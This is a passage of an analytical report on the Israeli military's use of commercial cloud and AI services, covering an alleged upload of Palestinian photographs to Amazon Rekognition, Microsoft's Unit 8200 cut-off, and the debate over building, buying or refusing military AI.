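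The revision probably changed little for Nimbus. The old pledge covered what Google itself designed and deployed, and it was never clear whether that included a customer's use of a general-purpose image tool for surveillance. Four years earlier, according to the leaked account, Google had also given up the right to restrict Israel's use. But critics did lose a simple test, because outsiders could have checked a ban on mass surveillance against the facts much more easily than they can judge whether a company's due diligence was adequate.

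Amazon has made fewer testable claims than Google. When reporters asked in 2024 about the military's use of its cloud, Amazon replied that it wanted to make its technology available to all its customers, "wherever they are located", according to the trade news site Data Center Dynamics. EFF said in 2026 that Amazon had never answered its letters about Nimbus, and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply but not sent one.

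### 3.5 million photographs

The most specific evidence about Amazon is a Guardian report of 16 November 2026 that the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The reporters, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, relied on leaked documents and military sources. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarised their findings. The military department responsible for the upload, called Rolling Stone, told Amazon it wanted to use Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, for a facial recognition project.

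The Rolling Stone database covers millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It includes identity-card photographs and information about relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the investigation. About 5.3 million people live in the two territories, so the upload would cover roughly two-thirds of them if it contained one photograph per person. Soldiers had also been photographing displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, but the reporters could not establish whether those pictures were in the upload.

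The documents therefore support the upload, its size and its stated purpose. It is unclear whether the project ever became operational, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a very short brief based on coverage in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The military reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages. The Jerusalem Post adds that the military also used it to identify suspected terrorists, but Joe Truzman of HonestReporting, who also read the Guardian's article, found that it mentioned only "facial recognition technology" in that connection, not Rekognition. Nobody has publicly linked a Rekognition result to a particular arrest or detention.

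It is also uncertain whether the project fell under Nimbus. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* reports that, under the contract, Israel moved sensitive intelligence and military data to Amazon and Amazon opened its Israeli data centres in 2023. Rolling Stone had been moving data there throughout that year. The photographs were probably moved the same way, but the published accounts cite no document placing the Rekognition work itself under Nimbus.

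### What a similarity score means

Face-matching software finds a face in a picture, converts its features into a list of numbers and compares the list with those from other pictures. The closer the two lists, the higher the similarity score. A search of a large collection returns as candidates the faces that score above a threshold the user sets. The person in the picture may not be among them. A score of 99 percent does not mean a 99 percent chance that the software has found the right person.

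The threshold matters more as the collection grows. In a hypothetical collection of photographs of 3.5 million people, where 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers look similar enough to pass the threshold, a search for one face would return about 35 wrong people. If 1,000 people walked through a checkpoint, the system would produce about 35,000 false candidates. With a stricter threshold that only 1 in 10 million pairs pass, it would produce about one false candidate for every three searches. But it would also miss more of the people it should find, especially in old photographs or blurred drone footage.

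The right threshold depends on how the matches will be used. An analyst looking for a hostage in a video may accept many false candidates, because checking them takes only time. The same setting at a checkpoint could lead soldiers to detain many innocent people. Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 percent for public safety uses and tells customers to have a person verify the results before making a decision. It is not known which threshold the Israeli military used or whether anyone reviewed the matches, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a register of AI incidents that relies on one press report.

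### How well the criticism holds up

HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, centered its complaint about the Guardian's article on Amazon's recommendation. Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, objected that the newspaper never told readers that Rekognition produces similarity scores, and never asked whether the military treated those scores as leads to verify or as sufficient grounds for detention. The explanation would have helped readers, but it gives no reason to doubt the upload. A tool that produces only possible matches is also more worrying when nobody outside the military knows how the military checks them.

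His best point is about errors. The Guardian cited a New York Times report that facial recognition in Gaza had wrongly flagged civilians as militants. That report was about software from the Israeli company Corsight, which military intelligence used alongside Google Photos, and not about Rekognition. Corsight's errors are therefore weak evidence about Rekognition's accuracy. But Hürriyet Daily News notes that they led to wrongful detentions, which shows what can happen when soldiers act on a false match.

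The Google Photos case also shows that a military can use commercial AI without a government contract. A Google spokesperson told The Intercept (2024) that Google Photos is free and widely available, and that it groups similar faces but does not identify unknown people. But a user who has labelled one picture of a person can find that person in others. The spokesperson declined to explain how the military's use fitted with Google's rule against using the product to cause serious harm.

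Truzman also pointed out that both reporters had worked on the documentary *NAZA*, which the Guardian disclosed only in a note at the bottom of the article. Readers should know this, but it has little bearing on whether the leaked documents are genuine. Neither Amazon nor the military has said they are not. He was also right that Amazon's relationship with the military began before the war, although the upload took place several months after the war started.

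As an example of good use, Truzman said he had used Rekognition to help identify three men linked to a murder during the attack of 7 October 2023. An investigator working on three suspects has far more time to look for other evidence about each possible match than soldiers who scan everyone at a checkpoint.

### What Amazon can see

Amazon told the Guardian that it has no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. It gave much the same answer about Nimbus a year earlier. It also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying that customers regularly visit for briefings and meetings. The Israeli military would not comment on services related to its operational needs.

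The reply may be accurate, but a cloud company can know what a customer's photographs are for without being able to see them. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the leaked documents show the military told Amazon the purpose of the upload. Amazon could look into that purpose without opening any files, as Microsoft did in its second review.

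Amazon's safety advice has the same weakness. If the company cannot see how a customer uses Rekognition, it cannot tell whether the customer set the threshold at 99 percent or 80, or whether a person checks the results. If the project fell under Nimbus, Amazon could not suspend the service without breaking its contract, whatever it found.

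## Should Israel's military build its own AI, keep buying it, or be refused it?

After Microsoft's cut-off in September 2025, Israelis who want the country to build its own AI could point to a foreign company switching off an intelligence unit's tools during a war. Campaigners who want US companies to stop supplying the military could cite the same decision as evidence that a supplier can be persuaded to act. A third group, mostly Israeli security researchers and officials, thinks the country will have to keep buying and should bargain for safer terms.

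### Build: the fear of the off switch

Soon after the cut-off, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler argued for home-built systems in an Israel Democracy Institute op-ed, *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*. She wrote that intelligence was only the first system at risk, because command dashboards, military maps, biometric border control and the app that carries air raid warnings also depend on commercial clouds, and a compliance officer abroad could disable any of them. She concluded that Israel needed either its own capacity or "ironclad contractual guarantees".

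Shwartz Altshuler thought that Google and Amazon could still enforce their usage rules under Project Nimbus, but the contract terms that leaked that October suggest that they could not and that Israel already had much of the guarantee she wanted. But a contract with a company does not bind the US government.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign users from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It cited national security, according to *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence* (Lorber, 2026), a policy paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order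 was brief and not aimed at Israel, but it is a better argument for building AI at home than the Microsoft affair, because no promise from a supplier could have prevented it.

Erez Askal, who has headed the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office since October 2025, is the most senior Israeli advocate of a national model. He is a reserve brigadier general who once led Unit 9900, the military's visual intelligence unit. In a speech at Tel Aviv University on 9 November 2026, he warned that countries without a plan would lose large parts of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. His targets included 2 gigawatts of power, 100,000 graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) and a "sovereign foundation model", according to i24NEWS's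 *Israel’s AI chief* (2026).

Askal spoke mainly about civilian infrastructure for electricity, water and healthcare. The institute he launched that day may work on fourth-grade maths and traffic jams on Highway 6, among other things. The military could presumably use a national model and its data centres too, but published accounts of the speech describe no plan for military AI.

Miriam Haart made the defence argument more directly on 28 November in the Jerusalem Post opinion piece *Israel built the Iron Dome*. Haart used to run a company that sold services built on other firms' frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models of the day). She considers relying on other firms' models normal for a company but a security risk for a state. Israel chose Rafael to develop the Iron Dome missile defence system in 2007, and the system was shooting down rockets by 2011. Haart wants Israel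 to take a similar approach to AI, with the 2027 state budget paying for a frontier model. She argues that AI-driven cyberattacks move too fast for human defenders, so whoever controls the best models will have the best defence.

Her main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems. Yossi Karadi, who heads Israel's National Cyber Directorate, wanted it to scan government networks. Haart wrote that the directorate "was denied immediate access".

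Karadi described it more mildly. In a May interview with Nextgov, *Iran’s hackers are coordinating more closely, Israel’s top cyberdefense official says* (2026), he called the effort a work in progress and said, "I haven't succeeded in it now, but hopefully I will." He did not say that anyone had refused him, and he would not name the companies he was talking to. The episode shows that Israel had to wait, which is a disadvantage if attackers do not have to.

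It also shows how demanding Haart's proposal is. Karadi wanted the best model available at that moment. A national model a year behind Anthropic's could miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model would find. Israel would therefore have to keep pace with the leading companies year after year, whereas Iron Dome had a much more stable task.

### What the military did after the cut-off

The military did not wait for a national model before finishing, in early December 2025, the move of its main computing centre and two software units into a new AI division. The division trains language models on data about combat, logistics and personnel, according to Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions*. It does this in one place partly for data security and partly because training is expensive.

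One project is a system to transcribe the military's own radio traffic within seconds, so commanders can read what crews in tanks, aircraft and ships are saying. The division also has a unit made up entirely of reservists. Officers had noticed during the war that people from technology companies could solve problems soldiers had worked on for months, according to Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* in The Times of Israel.

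Not all of this was a response to Microsoft. Globes reported that, since the day before the Hamas attack of October 2023, the military had tripled its stock of graphics processors and doubled the electricity it used for AI, adding nearly 4 megawatts. The defence establishment had also set up a research hub for military AI and autonomous weapons by January 2025 (Greenberg, 2025, *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*).

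The clearest change is in suppliers. Globes said that Google's and Amazon's servers in Israel would handle more of the military's work and Microsoft's and Oracle's less, and that the division would use open-source software extensively to avoid depending on one company. By May 2026, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Google and Amazon, according to unattributed estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft was left mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Its contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

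The Defense Ministry has also bought from Israeli companies. In August 2026 it placed a NIS 14.9 million order (about $5 million) with Jeen Defense, its third in five months, under an agreement worth up to NIS 45 million over two years. These figures come from a company press release reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*. Jeen's chief executive said its systems can work without an internet connection. The company calls its platform "sovereign" but did not say in the announcement who made the language models that run on it. If they are openly published foreign models, Israel would depend on others for new versions, though nobody could switch off the copies it already had.

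These steps reduce the power of any one supplier more than they reduce dependence on the United States. The military replaced a company that had kept the right to cut off service with two that had reportedly given up that right.

### Buy: the cost of independence

Haart herself writes that a frontier model usually costs billions of dollars to develop. Askal's directorate began with 20 positions and NIS 120 million (roughly $40 million), mostly for 2026. From 2027 it was due to receive NIS 13 million a year for salaries and running costs. This money was meant to set up an office and would not pay for a frontier model, but the government has not published a larger budget that would.

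Assaf Gilead, a journalist at Globes, examined the government's plan in an August 2026 analysis, published in The Jerusalem Post as *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*. He found that the plan stated an intention to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia processors within a few years, at an undisclosed cost, but had no itemised budget. The government also aimed to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, and three had agreed to come. Gilead noted that the prime minister was promoting the directorate as an election approached.

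An earlier plan backed by Jacob Nagel, a former general who advised the prime minister on AI strategy, put the cost at NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips. That comes to NIS 300,000 per chip, including the rest of the supercomputer. At the same rate, Askal's 100,000 processors would cost NIS 30 billion, or 250 times his directorate's initial budget. Power is another obstacle, since his target of 2 gigawatts is about 500 times the capacity the military added for AI during the war.

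Even that much money would not buy independence, because the chips come from an American company and are subject to US export controls. Lorber calls complete independence "an unrealistic and undesirable goal". She recommends that Israel negotiate long-term access with Washington and the leading AI companies, spread its purchases among suppliers, and invest in enough computing power to run advanced models locally if it has to. It should build its own models only where it has special needs, such as defence, intelligence and Hebrew. An earlier INSS policy paper, which covered AI data centres and electricity as well as chips, cited research on supply chains to make a similar case for managing dependence (INSS, 2026).

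Askal's position is closer to this than his talk of sovereignty suggests. In the November speech he also said that Israel must balance partnerships with the dominant foreign producers against control of the AI in its critical infrastructure. Haart quotes him as saying, "We need to build our own frontier model", but a "sovereign foundation model" could be a general model much smaller than a frontier model, which ministries would adapt to their own tasks and which would cost far less.

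The weakness of Lorber's plan is that preferred access would depend on another promise from Washington. A US administration that can cut off every foreign user overnight can also suspend an agreement with an ally. Haart adds that President Trump announced in November 2026 that the United States would end $4 billion a year in military aid to Israel. Lorber proposes having backups ready, which would limit the damage from losing access but not prevent it.

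The damage from losing access would depend on the task. Lorber says security bodies already use dedicated models for sensitive information, while defence research, software engineering and simulation rely increasingly on advanced commercial ones. If so, losing access would probably slow Israel's weapons developers before it affected an analyst reading intercepted Arabic. Unit 8200 had good reasons to build its own model for dialects and a closed network, but those reasons do not apply to general-purpose coding or finding security flaws, where Israel has no comparable store of data that the large companies lack.

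### Refuse: the campaign against the suppliers

Employee groups and human rights organisations reject the choice between building and buying because they object to what the military does with the technology. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft workers, wants the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military. EFF wants Google and Amazon to follow Microsoft's example, and thinks companies fail ethically when they say they merely provide a service that customers can use as they see fit.

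Their best argument is that a cloud company stays involved after the sale. It stores the recordings and runs the software for as long as the surveillance lasts, so it can stop contributing at any time. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one Unit 8200 source described how the calls stored in Azure were used. When soldiers lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, the source said, "that's where they find the excuse". If that is true, the service helped justify arrests that the military could not otherwise defend.

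The protests at Microsoft peaked in August 2025. Activists occupied part of a plaza at its Redmond headquarters, and police arrested 18 people, according to the news site ArcaMax. About a week later, seven protesters entered the office of Microsoft president Brad Smith and livestreamed their sit-in. Microsoft fired two software engineers who took part, Riki Fameli and Anna Hattle, citing serious breaches of company rules, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft уволила двух сотрудников за «захват» офиса президента компании* (2025), a Russian summary of a report by The Verge.

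Amazon suspended a software engineer, Ahmed Shahrour, in September 2025 after he emailed executives and posted in company channels to urge colleagues to protest against Nimbus. It later fired him. Google had fired dozens of workers by February 2025 over the related No Tech for Apartheid protests, according to Common Dreams.

The campaign continued after Microsoft's partial cut-off. Workers disrupted the company's Build conference on 2 and 3 June 2026, for the third year in a row, according to the campaign's own account in The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026). In July, Ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to join a "workers' intifada".

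In KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer and one of the organisers, said the cut-off proved that "direct action works". The order of events only partly supports him, because the Guardian's report prompted Microsoft's second review before the encampment and the sit-in. Earlier protests may have made the company more willing to act on the report, but the leaked documents probably mattered more.

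Smith wrote that Microsoft is "not a government" and, like any company, decides which products to offer its customers. That defends its right to refuse service as much as to provide it. Google told the Associated Press that it is committed to AI that protects people and "supports national security". Amazon stresses that its technology is available to all its customers. In these statements, none of the companies says whether a particular military use was acceptable.

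Israel's defenders say the surveillance protects Israelis from attack. Shwartz Altshuler describes it as a counterterror initiative and leaves the ethics for another article. Total refusal would affect more than mass surveillance, because Microsoft also supplies the ministry with cybersecurity and helped search for hostages. A company can try to refuse only the abusive uses, as Microsoft did. But it has to know what the customer is doing, and Microsoft and Amazon both say they cannot see this.

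### Do suppliers' rules restrain a military?

Yotam Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford and a former West Bank correspondent for Haaretz, explains why a supplier's rules might matter in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025). He argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and that Unit 8200, fiercely criticised for failing to foresee the Hamas attack, had every reason to expand its surveillance. When internal watchdogs and judges do not stop an abusive programme, a company that provides the infrastructure may be the only outsider able to do so.

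Microsoft's cut-off may have had little effect. The unit had reportedly stored calls in Azure for about three years before Microsoft acted, and Israeli military officials cited by Berger say it had backed up its data by then. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming operations, but nobody outside the military has been able to check. Israeli officials would have reason to deny harm even if there were some, because admitting it would encourage other companies to cut off service too.

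Microsoft's rules had a more visible effect on its own staff. Globes reported that in spring 2026 the company sent investigators to Israel and questioned Alon Haimovich, the head of its local office, over a claim that his management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. He and several managers in the branch's governance department left, and Microsoft France took over the branch temporarily. Microsoft announced that Haimovich was leaving but would not comment further. If the Globes account is right, his successor will probably ask more questions before signing a military contract.

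So a supplier's rules can restrain a military, but only if the supplier has kept the right to enforce them and somebody tells it about a breach, as journalists did in Microsoft's case.

Berger himself has doubts about letting companies decide how their products may be used. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to mass surveillance, should also worry about an agency that uses Word, Excel or Windows for the same programme. He wants companies to publish clear rules in advance, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say. A federal role would make the decision more accountable to Americans, but not to the Palestinians whose calls were recorded.

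### Does refusal only move the work elsewhere?

There is good evidence that some of the work moved. The call archive was reportedly bound for Amazon, and Globes' estimates suggest that other defence systems also changed supplier. Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* predicted that Microsoft's rivals might see an opportunity while other companies came to see Israel as a liability.

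Suppliers apply the same reasoning to one another. During the war, a Google employee warned in an internal document that the military would turn to Amazon if Google did not quickly give it more access, according to The Washington Post, as quoted by Common Dreams. In November 2024 another employee requested access to Gemini, Google's AI model, for the military, which wanted to develop its own assistant for processing documents and audio. Fear of losing the customer can thus lead all the companies to weaken their rules at once, and each can truthfully say that refusing alone would change little.

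But refusal by all the large suppliers could limit the scale of surveillance, at least for some years, even though refusal by one mostly causes inconvenience. Unit 8200 went to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's phone calls, according to intelligence sources whom Berger cites. Very few other companies could have taken Microsoft's place. If they and Microsoft had all refused in 2021, the unit would have had to buy and run far more of its own hardware or keep fewer calls. When OpenAI refused, Unit 8200 similarly had to do the work itself to get an Arabic model.

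Campaigners can also answer that someone who declines to take part in a wrong is not responsible for it merely because another person steps in. This argument justifies a company's refusal even if the military finds a substitute the next day, but it gives no reason to expect that refusal will reduce the number of Palestinians who are watched or arrested.

The worry about inspection is partly right, because no outside company can inspect a home-built model on a closed network. Berger expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. But the cloud suppliers were not inspecting the military's files either.

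Using a foreign cloud creates witnesses and records, without which the call archive might never have come to light. When soldiers build and run a system themselves, far fewer people can speak about it, and most of them risk prosecution if they do.
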